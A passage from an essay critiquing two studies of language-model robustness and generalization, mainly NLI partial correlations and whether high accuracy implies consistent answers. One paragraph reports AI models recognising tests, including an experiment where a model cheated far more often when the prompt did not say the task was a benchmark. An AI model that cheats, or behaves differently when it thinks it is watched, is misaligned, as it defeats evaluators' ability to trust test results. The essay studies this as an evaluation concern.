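The scores on P and Q rise together, with a correlation of 0.90. But whenever P's score is one point above its predicted value, Q's is one point below, so their partial correlation is −1. The ordinary correlation reflects only the model's improvement at the task during training.

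In the experiments, some pairs of test sets had strong positive partial correlations and others had negative ones. The correlation for the same pair could be positive for one model and negative for another. Larger models didn't show stronger correlations, and neither SNLI nor MNLI consistently produced them. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that claims about generalization need several test sets.

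The table of accuracies alone supports that advice. The unstable correlations are harder to interpret. OPT 30B was close to guessing on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI, so its small ups and downs there may have little to do with ability. For example, a model that starts to answer "yes" more often will do slightly better on a test set where most answers are "yes" and slightly worse on one where most are "no". That could produce a negative correlation even if its understanding stayed the same. Neighboring checkpoints also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate training runs.

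The study is also limited to NLI, and its checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. It measures whether a model's scores on two tests fluctuate together during training, which isn't quite what someone choosing between finished models needs to know.

### Does high accuracy make a model consistent?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each model answered every question 24 times, once for each combination of prompt wording (two versions), number of worked examples (two or four), noise (none, replaced spaces, or random characters at both ends) and output randomness (two settings). They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

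Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across the 54 combinations of model and dataset. On IMDb, where all the models classified 95% to 97% of film reviews correctly, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. Both scores were lower on harder datasets. The researchers conclude that consistency comes with mastery of a task and isn't mainly a property of the model. They suggest that less effort could go into measuring robustness separately, and that models are ready for use on tasks they have mastered.

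High average accuracy guarantees high consistency only when accuracy is close to 100%. A question with inconsistent answers has at least one wrong answer out of 24, so if average accuracy is 99%, at least 76% of questions have consistent answers. At 97% accuracy, the minimum is only 28%, so the high consistency on IMDb is not guaranteed by accuracy alone.

Even so, the 92.4% is misleading because the two scores aren't fully independent. Right answers always agree, but wrong answers to a multiple-choice question can differ, so a model that gets more questions right will usually be more consistent for that reason alone. The two easiest datasets, IMDb and BoolQ, also have only two possible answers, so even wrong answers agree.

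The comparison with chance doesn't solve this problem. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues computed how often a model would be right in all 24 presentations of a question if each answer were an independent draw with the same chance of success. The result is 48% for a model with 97% accuracy and under 1% for one with 80%. The models were far more consistent than this baseline. But a model that always gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right and gives the same wrong answers to the other 20 is perfectly consistent, so beating the baseline may show little more than that some questions are easier than others.

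Differences between the six dataset averages also make up about 87% of the variation in accuracy, based on the study's table of scores. The 92.4% therefore mainly shows that models are less consistent on harder datasets. It is weaker evidence that more accurate models are more consistent on the same dataset. For example, two open models from OpenAI had almost the same accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, that difference is more than three standard errors.

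The researchers also analyzed ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets about reading tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness at the level of datasets. The correlation within individual datasets varies. It is 0.98 across the 14 models listed for WikiTableQuestions, but −0.11 for FinQA, which concerns financial reports. The FinQA result is largely due to Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 4% of the dataset right but had the highest robustness score, 63%. Without that model, the correlation is 0.61. ToRR measures robustness by how much the score on each question varies between presentations, so a model that always fails counts as robust.

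The claim about readiness for use goes further than these results allow. Consistency on IMDb was 81% to 94%, so some harmless change in presentation altered the answer for 6 to 19 reviews in 100. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in use. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark.

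### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies measure different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues change only how the questions look, so the right answers stay the same. Boglioni and colleagues change the dataset, which changes the subject, the style and the cues that predict the right answer. OPT 30B could give the same answer to every rewording of an SNLI pair and still score at chance on PAWS. A model that treats two sentences as equivalent whenever they contain the same words would answer consistently on both datasets but get many PAWS pairs wrong.

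They also treat accuracy differently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use it to explain robustness, while Boglioni and colleagues remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy and study what remains. If in-distribution accuracy explained everything, only noise would remain, and the correlations would be unstable, as they were. The correlations therefore suggest that, beyond accuracy on the training task, these models have no general robustness that helps on every test set, but they don't show that ability fails to transfer. A lack of general robustness would agree with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that robustness depends more on the task than on the model. But accuracy on the training task can't be the whole explanation, because OPT 30B and OLMo 2 32B were within two points of each other on SNLI and 20 points apart on PAWS.

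Some evidence suggests that consistency on altered inputs predicts accuracy on new data. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) generated ten slightly altered versions of each test input and measured the share that received the model's most common answer. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. Across 3,222 models, most of them text classifiers, and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains, this share correlated strongly with accuracy on the test domain.

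For text, though, the new domains were other categories of Amazon reviews and other genres within MNLI. These shifts are mild, and nobody designed them to make a familiar cue misleading. Ng and colleagues also had to train many of the models with some deliberately wrong labels to get a wide enough range of results. Wrong labels can lower both consistency and accuracy, and so strengthen the correlation between them.

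A more demanding experiment would compare many models with about the same accuracy on SNLI and test whether those that are more consistent across presentations do better on PAWS and HANS. There is reason to doubt that they would, because a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will keep giving that answer under any rewording that preserves the overlap. It would therefore appear consistent on SNLI but do poorly on HANS.
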